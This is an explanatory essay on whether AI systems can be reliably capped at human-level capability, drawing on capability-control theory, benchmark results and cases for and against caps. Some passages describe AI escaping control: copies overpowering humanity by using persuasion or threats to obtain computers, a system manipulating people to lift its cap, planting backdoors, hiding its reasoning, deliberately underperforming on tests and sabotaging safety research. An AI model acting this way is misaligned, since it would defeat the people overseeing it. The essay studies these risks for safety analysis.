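# Can an AI system be reliably capped at roughly human-level capability?

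## What a capability cap is and what "human level" means

A capability cap is a deliberate upper limit on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Some people who worry about advanced AI propose setting that limit at about human level, so that developers would build systems that can do a skilled person's work but no stronger ones. They reason that people have long practice in checking, overruling and dismissing other people, but none in doing so with something far more capable than themselves. Others doubt that anyone could reliably stop at human level. A third group would set limits but raise them as safeguards improve. The disagreement is hard to follow or settle without knowing what a cap would act on and which human "human level" refers to.

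### Able, willing and permitted

A capability cap limits what an AI system is able to do, whereas many of the safety measures that AI companies use leave its abilities unchanged. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, but the knowledge stays in the model, and a user who finds the right wording or retrains the model may still get at it. Access restrictions limit who may use a system and for what purpose. Confinement, which researchers often call boxing, keeps the system in a sealed computing environment so that its outputs reach the world only through channels its operators control.

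In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight research problems. Two Anthropic models refused one of the eight, and Jaffe and Sherburn recorded the refusals as missing data, not as failures. This is the right way to measure ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the work. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a case of confinement. In August, OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have "critical" hacking ability under the company's own safety standard. It then required staff to run Astra in research environments with tighter security, which did not make the model any less capable.

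The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Capability control restricts what an AI can do, and motivation selection restricts its goals. Capability control has four branches, which the EA Forum entry *Capability control method* also lists: boxing, incentive methods, tripwires and stunting. Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings to reward good behaviour. Tripwires are automatic checks that shut the system down at signs of danger. Stunting limits the system's intellectual faculties or the information it can reach, for instance by running it on slow hardware.

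A capability cap is a form of what Bostrom calls stunting. It limits the abilities a system would still have if somebody let it out of confinement. Capability control is a broader category, because Bostrom also includes boxing, which limits what a system can do by confining it. Bostrom thought it would be hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe without also making it useless.

### Where a model's abilities come from

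Most of the systems in question are language models, and a developer could try to cap one at any stage of making or running it.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and has it predict each next word fragment. After every batch of predictions, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the fragments that came next more probable. The model develops skills such as French and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the text.

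Reinforcement learning comes later. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, an automatic check or another model scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can use this stage to train particular skills, such as writing programs that pass their tests.

To run the finished model as an agent, a developer wraps it in software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a goal, and the model writes a command. The scaffold then runs the command, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next step. This loop can run for days. In one of Jaffe and Sherburn's set-ups, the agent wrote and ran code on a specialised AI chip, read its own logs and submitted solutions for scoring, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of elapsed time.

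All of these stages affect the final capability, including the last, in which the parameters no longer change. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, and then in a scaffold that kept it thinking while its experiments ran. The more text the model generated, the more efficient its research became. Adding the scaffold brought an estimated gain of 38% over maximum effort, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no gain. So whoever sets a cap has to specify what it applies to. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) separates the model layer from the system layer, which includes tools and interfaces. A model that is below the cap on its own may well be above it with a better scaffold.

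### Which human, which tasks, how long, with what help

"Human level" means performance about equal to a skilled person's on a specified set of tasks, with specified time and tools. People usually leave most of these details out, but each one can change whether a system counts as human level.

Take the choice of human. Morris and colleagues propose to compare a model either with a representative sample of adults or with a sample of experts, and to express the gap in units of human variation. If $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores, the model's relative standing is

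$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

A value of 0 is the human average, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They clip extreme values, at 3 in their example, so that one outlier can't dominate the rest. They calculate these values for two 2025 Google models on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

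| Model and test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

The table uses two different groups of humans for comparison. Morris and colleagues treat the AIME competitors as experts, while the puzzle scores come from a broader sample of people. The mathematics figures would be far higher if measured against the general public.

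TasteVal uses a different human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 specialists who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, assigned at least two to each problem, and took the best attempt on each as the baseline. Because this combines different people's attempts, no single person has to be that good at all eight problems.

Whether a system counts as "human level" also depends on whether it gets the same time as the experts or the same money. The specialists got 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on their field beforehand, then worked under the same limits on chips and time as the models. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including salary, while a run by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn think agents could do significantly better if as much money were spent on them as on the experts. A system that matches experts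 in the same number of hours could therefore perform well above human level on the same budget.

The specialists could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but working researchers can. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If "human level" means the level of a person with current tools, it rises whenever the tools improve, and so does a cap tied to it.

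The meaning of "human level" also depends on which tasks are tested. Psychologists' schemes of cognitive ability have ten to twenty broad headings, Morris and colleagues note, while one American catalogue of work has 232 activities and a European one about 14,000 skills. With a short list, a respectable average can hide a dangerous speciality, but testing 14,000 skills one by one is impractical. The wording of a task matters too. Opus 5.0 scored above the best experts on one version of four TasteVal problems and below them on a nearly identical version. Its efficiency was 1.12 times theirs when it was given the scoring method and 0.54 times when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and 0.54 is a lower bound because the experts had the scoring method.

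### Above and below at once

This matters more because AI systems have improved unevenly, reaching human level on different tasks at different times. "Jaggedness" means being above human level on some tasks and below it on others at the same time. People are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues count a model as jagged only where its peaks and valleys differ from the human ones. They point out that a system can be human-level on average and still have a profile that no human has. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over the two tests in the table is about half a standard deviation above the human mean, which doesn't describe its performance on either test. Morris and colleagues also guess that more, or different, pretraining text may make a profile more even, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may make it less even.

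TasteVal, published in late 2026, tests how well a model chooses experiments in AI research. The model only proposes experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed second agent writes and runs the code. The main result is a ratio: the computing time the best recruited expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. For Opus 5.5 the ratio was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needed less than half as much experimental computing. Opus 5.5 was therefore better than the best recruited expert at deciding what to try next on these problems, though they were small and had quick, clean scoring, which probably favors the models.

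The other figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November post that shares its main title with one from September. It estimates how many of the real tasks OpenAI's researchers give to AI agents are finished without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, as The Rundown AI reported. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

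These percentages are an imperfect comparison with people because OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need, rather than giving people the same tasks and counting how often they fail. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Even so, an employee who needed help to finish more than half of their half-day assignments would hardly count as skilled.

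The two figures also describe different companies' models, so on their own they do not prove that any one system is this uneven, but closer comparisons also suggest it. In the strongest human runs in the TasteVal transcripts, people first measured how much results vary by chance, and later threw out any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which scored at about expert level overall, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Fable 5, from the same family, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. In these models, skill at choosing the next experiment has not come with equal skill at choosing the better project.

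There is less solid evidence that humans are still ahead of models at invention. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the specialists' submissions did either.

Because AI abilities are uneven, a rule that no system may exceed skilled people at any task would now mean going below existing models in some fields, not just stopping before the next one. Opus 5.5 already breaks that rule, on Jaffe and Sherburn's evidence, and Gemini 3 Pro was far above its human comparison group in competition mathematics in 2025. The rule could also make systems much weaker in other fields. If a developer could only lower all of Gemini 3 Pro's abilities together, bringing its mathematics down to the competitors' average would put it 1.82 standard deviations below the average person on visual puzzles, near the bottom 3% if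 human scores follow a bell curve.

Looser rules avoid this drawback but protect less. A cap on average performance would allow superhuman skill at hacking if weakness elsewhere, such as at puzzles, offset it. A cap on the weakest ability, the "floor" that Morris and colleagues use to measure progress towards general AI, would not limit the strongest abilities. Capping only the fields where superhuman skill is dangerous would restrict the system less than a cap on every ability, but it requires knowing which fields those are and being able to hold one ability down while related ones improve.

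### What "reliably capped" requires

For a system to count as reliably capped at human level, four things have to be true.

1. The developer can set the level. It must be possible to choose the limit beforehand and have training end up under it, although neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning has a control marked in human units.

2. Somebody can verify it. A low test score is evidence of a cap only if the testers brought out the best performance the model is capable of. A model that refuses, or that deliberately does badly, can produce the same score as one that lacks the ability.

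3. The cap survives modification and combination. Users can retrain a model, give it better tools or let it think for longer, and they can run many copies at once. In October OpenAI's agents put in an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, The Rundown AI reported, so a limit on one copy is a long way from a limit on what one person can set in motion.

4. Staying under the cap is enough for safety. A skilled human can do serious damage, and a system with human-level abilities might too. An uneven profile makes this harder to judge, and Morris and colleagues see it cutting both ways. A system with deep gaps may depend on people to fill them, which lowers the risk that it escapes control. Or it may combine great skill in a narrow field with too little common sense to use that skill safely.

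## The case for holding AI at about human level

People who want to cap AI at about human level accept that a skilled person can do serious damage, but they point out that societies have long experience of containing damage on that scale. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that the world is already full of clever people pursuing their own plans, who are "more-or-less manageable". He doesn't expect AI to stay at about human level on its own, because competition between developers and AI's growing ability to improve AI would push it further. He therefore wants governments to impose a limit, mainly by capping the computation used to train and run models.

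No single author sets out the whole argument in this form, but its supporters share three premises:

1. People can oversee a mind that is no more able than theirs.
2. Most of the benefits of AI do not need general systems with superhuman ability.
3. A limit on ability protects people even if the system's goals are wrong.

If all three are true, people lose fairly little by capping AI, and they can stay in charge without first solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals people intend it to have.

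### Overseeing an equal

Aguirre supports the first premise mostly by describing how control fails when the gap is large. The head of a big company can't follow everything the staff do, but can understand the broad picture and make the main decisions. If everyone else in the company worked a hundred times faster, they would get through about five months of work each day. With a superintelligence, a system far beyond people in every field, the gap would be in understanding as well as speed, and Aguirre compares the human in charge to a fern trying to run General Motors.

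He also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the study of control systems. Roughly, as he puts it, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary. The law explains why a large gap is dangerous, but it doesn't put the threshold at human level. Applied strictly, it would also rule out ordinary management, since a department can vary in more ways than its head can respond to. Managers cope because they only need to control a few outcomes, and rules and budgets limit much of the rest. The case for human level specifically comes from experience with people.

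For that experience to carry over, "no more able" has to cover speed, memory and stamina as well as skill. Aguirre notes that an AI system of equal skill would still not tire, could run faster on more hardware, and could pass on everything it knows by being copied. The overseers would also need someone who can judge the system's work in its strongest field, which is harder when its abilities are uneven, and they would have to keep judging it. Aguirre worries about a boss whose AI adviser is right so often that the boss ends up just clicking "yes", and this could happen even if the adviser were no cleverer than the boss.

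Some researchers reject intelligence as the basis for regulation. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, contrast capping with an approach they call "eternal creativity", which focuses on whether a system can consciously create and understand explanations. On this view, any system that can do so is unpredictable at any level of intelligence, as people are, so a human-level cap wouldn't make it controllable. A supporter of the cap could answer that societies manage without predicting what people will think of because each person's power is small enough for others to respond in time.

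### Limits copied from the human brain

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Trazzi and Yampolskiy tried to work out how to make an artificial general intelligence (AGI) no more capable than an average person. AGI is a loose term for AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They call a system "artificially stupid" at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match a human. Game designers already do something similar when they make a computer-controlled enemy miss its first shot so that the player notices the attack. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to use the idea for safety because AI tends to pass human level soon after reaching it, as it did at the board game Go.

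The hardware limits are meant to stop the system from thinking like a human but much faster.

- **Storage.** The brain has about $5 \times 10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between its cells, and might hold up to $10^{15}$ bits. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would allow far less, because a machine might store knowledge more compactly. They consider anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe: the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12, and a system with its own copy would have human knowledge permanently to hand.
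- **Working memory.** People can keep only about seven items in mind. The machine's short-term memory would hold two or three pointers to entries in its long-term store, and it would retrieve them more slowly than a person does. Trazzi and Yampolskiy give no figure for this, because the brain's own retrieval rate is hard to estimate.
- **Processing time.** The machine would pause over a complex image for about 100 milliseconds, as the brain does. Its decisions would follow Hick's law, under which the time to choose is $T = a + bH$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the options. With $n$ equally likely options, $H = \log_2 n$, so each doubling of the options adds the same delay.
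- **Clock speed and computing power.** Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs through about two billion cycles. But the brain does far more in parallel, so a processor slowed to the brain's rhythm might not be able to show human-level intelligence in real time. Limiting operations per second to the brain's total, at most about $10^{17}$ on one of Bostrom's estimates, could be too loose, because a machine with better algorithms than the brain's could do more with fewer operations.

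A slow machine could still think better than any human, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy also propose software limits. These include barring the machine from rewriting its own code and deliberately building in fourteen human biases.

| Bias | Intended effect on the machine |
| --- | --- |
| Planning fallacy (underestimating what a plan will take) | Its plans for a takeover or betrayal fail |
| Functional fixedness (seeing only the usual use of a thing) | It doesn't find harmful new uses for objects |
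| Information bias (gathering more information than a decision needs) | It thinks for longer and makes fewer errors |
| Processing difficulty effect (remembering better what took more effort to take in) | It prefers careful arguments to simple, harmful actions |
| Spotlight effect (overestimating how much others notice) | It behaves the same with little supervision as with a lot |
| Omission bias (judging harmful acts worse than harmful inaction) | It rates bad actions far below doing nothing |
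| Status quo bias (preferring things as they are) | It favours leaving its surroundings unchanged |
| Conservatism (changing one's mind too little) | It keeps its original values |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one believes) | It keeps finding reasons to help people |
| Bandwagon effect (adopting the views of one's group) | It picks up the values of the people around it |
| Authority bias (deferring to authority figures) | It prefers conventional opinions to extreme ones |
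| System justification (defending existing arrangements) | It defends human values and doesn't promote revolution |
| Courtesy bias (avoiding opinions that might offend) | It avoids aggressive behaviour |
| Mere-exposure effect (liking what is familiar) | It comes to mean well by people |

Only the first two clearly reduce what the machine can do. Most of the others try to give it good motives by changing what it prefers, so they would fail if its designers got those motives wrong. Conservatism would preserve bad values as firmly as good ones. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves warn that some biases can lead to irrational behaviour and that designers should add them with caution.

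Today's language models don't fit the design. Aguirre says the largest have up to trillions of parameters, and even at one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, a hundred times the storage limit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy had in mind networks that imitate the parts of the brain, and they concede that a system under such tight limits might not be generally intelligent. They also argue that completely specifying the limits of human thought is at least as hard as building a machine that can pass for human in any conversation. The part of their proposal that still applies is that a cap should cover speed and memory as well as skill.

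### What people would still get

Aguirre thinks people differ too much for there to be one human level, and he doesn't try to copy the brain. He thinks the worst danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks or consequential actions without much supervision. Generality is breadth of ability, including the ability to do tasks the system wasn't trained for. Intelligence is competence at mental work, which Aguirre considers strong when a system matches human experts at the tasks the system does best. Only people now combine all three at a high level. A machine that did so could replace workers outright and pursue its goals in any field without help.

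A system that lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence is easier to control, and Aguirre would let developers build many of these. Examples include an "oracle" that reasons well about anything but only answers questions, a car that can drive itself but do nothing else, and a personal assistant that runs errands but isn't especially clever. Developers could also build general systems at human level, with great care as those approach the overlap of all three properties. For systems inside the overlap, developers would need approval before training and a guarantee of bounded risk before release. Aguirre doesn't think anyone can give such a guarantee for AI made by current methods.

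Aguirre wrote this in March 2025, when his example of a system without strong autonomy was GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing many tasks of several hours unaided, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was choosing AI experiments better than the best recruited experts. By his definitions, such systems are in the overlap or close to it. They still fall short of what he calls full AGI, which does essentially all human mental work at the level of top experts. His rule would therefore put some existing products under its strictest licensing, as well as stopping future ones.

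Aguirre supports the second premise by arguing that much of AI's value comes from tools. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Aguirre says physics and medicine already have researchers who would make good use of better instruments. A developer with a fixed computing budget could use half of it to build a general model of near-human ability and the other half to make that model superhuman in a narrow field.

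The premise is true only if the problems people most want solved can be broken into pieces that such tools can handle, with people and human-level assistants doing the rest. Predicting a protein's shape is one such piece. Curing a disease involves many other steps, and Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He argues that waiting is still much better than rushing, because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits later if they turn out to be safe. People who die in the meantime would miss them. So the premise depends on how long the delay would be and how likely faster development is to end in disaster.

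### Safety with the wrong goals

The third premise is the main reason to want a cap. According to Aguirre, nobody has a method, even in theory, for making an AI system care deeply and reliably about people. He compares the problem to that of high-functioning psychopaths, who know how they are supposed to behave and can behave that way without caring. Societies survive such people partly because one person can do only so much harm before others step in. A cap would limit an AI system in a similar way. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, meaning that the system is safe because it couldn't do the harm even if it tried.

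In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that an upper bound on a system's effects puts a lower bound on people's power to interrupt it. If the system's abilities are limited, its effects stay small enough for people to notice them before they become unacceptable. The operators can then step in, because the system isn't capable enough to get round them. Mateusz expects that people could still interrupt a system somewhat more capable than a safe one. If so, overshooting the limit a little would still leave time to correct the mistake.

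The argument is weakest in assuming that people will notice harmful behavior in time to stop it. Operators can watch a laboratory robot and stop it, but if a software agent plants a security flaw in a widely used program, people may see nothing wrong until somebody exploits it. Mateusz lists hidden reasoning among the ways his approach could fail.

The system must also be unable to lift its own cap. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest encrypting its code. They say a system of human intelligence would not be skilled enough at manipulation to talk a person into changing the code. That seems to dismiss the risk too quickly, since ordinary swindlers talk people into giving up their passwords and savings.

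Finally, the worst a capped system could do has to be tolerable. Aguirre notes that a rich person with bad intentions could already try to hire a team of chemists to make a weapon, but would have trouble finding chemists who would agree. A loyal AI system with expert skills would remove that obstacle without being superhuman. Because the bad goals in this case are the user's, Aguirre also wants strict limits on the public release of powerful models. This third premise is more convincing for a machine that tries to take over than for a person who misuses one.

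### Whether a useful system must be dangerous

Bostrom doubted that anyone could make a system weak enough to be safe but still useful. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky had already proposed a kind of system meant to be both, which he called "tool AI". A tool would work out the best action and explain it, as Google Maps does with a route, and a person would decide whether to take it. Mateusz summarises three objections. Systems that act for themselves are more useful, so owners will be tempted to let their tools act. Developers could also stretch the definition of a tool, which is loose. Finally, a sufficiently capable system with a goal may act for itself as a way to achieve that goal.

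His own answer is to let the system act, but only in a narrow field. Its designers would make it strong in the abilities the job needs and weak in those that could help it escape control. He conjectures that there is a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems capable enough to bring the main benefits of superintelligence but not capable enough to be catastrophic. An AI laboratory assistant, for example, would read the literature, search for possible drugs and test them on tissue, but each experiment would need outside approval. It would not understand human psychology well enough to manipulate people, or have the computer skills to copy itself elsewhere.

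AlphaFold shows that systems of this kind can be valuable. Mateusz also points to gaps in general models such as OpenAI's o1, which in early 2025 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses. This is weaker evidence because nobody chose that gap, and a cap requires designers to create the gaps they want and maintain them.

Programming is a harder case. Mateusz's software agent must be good at engineering but unable to deliberately plant a backdoor, although a programmer who can find and close backdoors already knows most of what it takes to make one. He calls fields like this "high-risk" because the useful and harmful abilities are hard to separate, and he says they are common. He would use bounded AI to automate only the parts of AI safety research that people can reliably check. Aguirre similarly concedes that pushing hard on one of his three properties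 tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models to be poor planners, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Narrow tools are therefore a good answer to Bostrom's doubt in fields like protein research, but a much weaker one in programming, where developers already use general agents.

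## The case that human level is not a dependable stopping point

Critics of a human-level cap make three different claims: that developers couldn't hold a system below the limit at all, that they couldn't tell where the limit should go, and that a system under the limit could still do catastrophic harm. Only the first, if true, would rule a cap out, because developers might solve the other problems by moving the limit or adding other safeguards.

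### No natural ceiling

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's safety plans partly on the "no human ceiling" assumption that AI will not stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable human. They support this assumption with three claims.

One is that AI is already far better than the best people at some tasks. The strongest chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated $D$ points above an opponent should score on average

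$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 761 gives 0.988, so the program should take almost 99% of the points. This is only a rough comparison, because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. Programs have also beaten the best humans at Go and shogi, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than any scientist.

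Those systems are narrow, but Shah and colleagues also claim that AI is becoming more general. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could translate, answer questions and do arithmetic at a basic level. In 2024, o1 reached the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, did as well as the top 500 American students on a qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad, and beat people with doctorates on a graduate science test. Shah and colleagues expect that as single systems take on more tasks, they will pass human level at more of those tasks.

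Finally, they claim there is no principled reason for improvement to stop at the level of the best humans. They looked for one and found none, though they admit this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal". They add that superhuman systems often work quite differently from people, so human limits need not apply to them, and that more computation has so far brought more ability.

General systems have gone much further since Shah and colleagues wrote. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists feats that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow (a famous open problem) and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. Some of this work requires very expensive runs, so the feats don't show what a single copy could do on one person's budget. But they show that general systems can now do things the best human specialists had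 not managed.

Genewein and colleagues, who also work mostly at Google DeepMind, discuss one principled argument for a ceiling, the "abstraction barrier". AI trained on human writing gets its concepts ready-made, and it may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. They imagine training a model on as much text as today's models get, but with only science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model would reach general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. If today's models have the same weakness, they may surpass people only in speed and memory.

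The thought experiment sets a very high bar, because getting from pre-Newtonian science to relativity took many people more than two centuries. A model that couldn't invent concepts might still know every existing field and work in all of them faster than any person, which would be beyond human level. Genewein and colleagues consider it "implausible" that progress would stall exactly at human level, though they say they have low confidence in this. They think AI is more likely either to level off sooner or to continue past human level fairly smoothly.

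Human level is also not a special point on theoretical scales of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues take theirs from the Legg–Hutter score, which for an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

The sum covers every task $\mu$ that a computer could simulate. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected reward on the task, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. People fall somewhere on this continuum, below its theoretical maximum. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, so developers couldn't use it to set a cap. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities shaped by evolutionary pressures, so there is no reason to expect the most capable machines to have the same strengths.

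Shah and colleagues conclude that safety work must draw on AI, because people alone can't oversee systems far more capable than they are. AI would start by assisting safety researchers and take on increasingly hard work until it did the vast majority of the thinking. Each generation of systems would help align the next. They expect the handover to be a period of higher risk, because research would move fast and leave people little time to make decisions. The plan also requires the early systems to be aligned, since a system with other goals could sabotage research that people find hard to check. A supporter of a cap could see these risks as a good reason to stop before people have to rely on such systems.

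### Imposing a ceiling

A cap may still be possible without a natural ceiling, just as a manufacturer can fit a speed limiter to a lorry that could otherwise exceed the legal limit. Shah and colleagues predict what will happen if developers keep going, which leaves open whether developers could stop. Genewein and colleagues include "regulatory capping" among the things that might hold AI back, although they think economic and military rivalry could override it.

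Shah and colleagues also assume that general ability will not make large, sudden jumps as long as computing power, research effort and other inputs grow gradually, which supports the case for a cap. If they are right, a developer who increased those inputs in small steps would get close to the limit before crossing it, and could stop there. But the steps might follow each other very quickly once AI was doing much of the research.

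Still, a natural ceiling would hold for everyone without any effort, whereas people would have to set, check and enforce an imposed one.

### Too weak to be useful or too strong to be safe

According to a summary of Bostrom's chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that designers who stunt an AI system face a dilemma over how much to limit it. A system limited too much becomes just another piece of "dumb" software, while one limited too little can overcome its limits. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, describes the danger as the system improving itself repeatedly until it is out of control.

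Suppose, for simplicity, that ability lies on a single scale. Let $u$ be the lowest level at which a system is useful, and $d$ the lowest at which it can improve itself out of control. A system can be both useful and safe only if $u < d$. If training can miss its target by up to $e$ in either direction, the developer needs $d - u > 2e$ to be sure of landing in the gap between them. That gap may be small, and nobody knows where $d$ is, though Bostrom's dilemma doesn't prove that there is no gap.

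There is more evidence about this now than there was in 2014. AI systems do a great deal of valuable work, and none has improved itself out of human control, so there is some gap. It is less clear how far up the gap extends, because AI already helps to build AI. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could keep improving AI:

- **Better designs.** Systems write better code for their successors or design better chips to run them on.
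- **Reusable work.** Systems produce tools, proofs and notes that save later systems effort or become their training data.
- **Division of labour.** Groups of systems specialise, then use the resources they save to grow and specialise further.

A system has to work on its own code or hardware to improve its design, but it can also become more capable without doing so, by building up a library of tools. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's ban on self-rewriting would therefore not stop a capped system from improving in this second way.

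Self-improvement might also stall. Genewein and colleagues think evaluation is one of the most plausible obstacles. A system that keeps changing itself needs to tell which changes are improvements, and nobody knows how to test general ability well above human level. Experiments and chip-making also take time, however fast the researcher thinks. Jebari and Lundborg (2019), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, expect machines to overtake people slowly, because people vary more in practical skill, or "techne", than in intelligence. They infer that human organisations could control AI. A slow change would give people time to notice that a limit was too loose and tighten it, though they still wouldn't know in advance where to set it.

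Readers of *Superintelligence 13* disagreed about whether the many abilities of real systems make stunting easier. One argued that with so many parts, it is hard to improve some and leave the rest alone, and compared the problem to giving people stimulants, which speed up the whole mind and often leave it motivated about the wrong things. Another thought that more parts gave designers more to adjust, and proposed keeping a system ignorant of certain subjects, including computers, chip design, genetics and explosives. This reader agreed with Bostrom that the result would be of limited use, but thought it would make an excellent service robot. A third doubted that keeping a system ignorant of programming languages would work, because analysing structure is probably part of general intelligence.

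A cautious designer might have to give up a lot of usefulness, because programming is now one of the most valuable things AI does and also one of the abilities that matter most for self-improvement. Shah and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in preventing misuse. They say that removing a dangerous ability entirely would be ideal, but that nobody has found a dependable way to do it and that it might spoil too many good uses.

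### Dangerous abilities before general parity

Even if a developer could cap a system at exactly human level, the cap might not prevent what people mostly worry AI will do, such as breaking into a power grid, helping someone make a weapon or taking over AI research. None of these requires the full range of human abilities, so a system might be able to do them while still being worse than people at much else.

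A machine can also make up for a skill it lacks with one it has. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, though Kasparov may well have judged positions better. Go programs that could beat the best professionals had a weakness that amateurs could exploit once they knew about it. An AI's lack of some human ability is therefore reassuring only if the harm in question depends on that ability.

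Hacking is the clearest example so far of a dangerous skill arriving before general human-level ability. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median person on most mental tasks, and they think current models are not yet general enough to count. But AI has already found, confirmed and drafted patches for the Linux flaws they mention. These were "local privilege-escalation" flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account gain administrator powers. The AI was helping defenders here, but an attacker could use it to find flaws to exploit. A rule that took effect only when a system matched people in general would have come too late to cover this skill.

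Google DeepMind already sets its misuse thresholds by specific ability. Shah and colleagues explain that testers give a model tasks that represent a particular kind of misuse, and decide in advance what score will require the company to add safeguards. A model might reach the hacking threshold long before it could run a small business.

Human level may still be a useful rough guide to when serious risks will appear. Shah and colleagues focus on AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, following earlier researchers who identified this as the level at which many of the most severe risks are likely to emerge. Some dangers will probably arrive sooner, but many may arrive at around the same time.

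The wrong-threshold argument is strong against a single cap on average or general ability, but it doesn't show that caps are impossible. It supports separate limits on dangerous abilities, and some of those limits might have to be set well below expert level.

### What human-level thinking can already do

A more basic objection is that human-level ability is already enough to change the world. People built every city, government and nuclear weapon, and people with ordinary abilities have seized control of countries. A system that could think as well as a person and had enough time to act might do a great deal of damage without becoming superhuman.

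In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that "merely human-level" AI could overpower humanity if there were enough copies and they worked together. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

Karnofsky thinks AI systems could get around people switching off their servers by using persuasion, payment or threats to get others to rent property and computers for them. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in revolutions can start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to succeed together. If he is right, this weakens the argument that people would notice a capped system's harmful effects in time to step in.

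However, history's biggest changes took many people, often over generations. The objection therefore depends on how many copies of a capped system run, how fast, and for how long.

According to Genewein and colleagues, an AI system can move to a new computer when its old one wears out, and operators can pause it and restart it later. Even a single copy running at human speed could therefore pursue a plan for longer than any person lives, if nobody stopped it.

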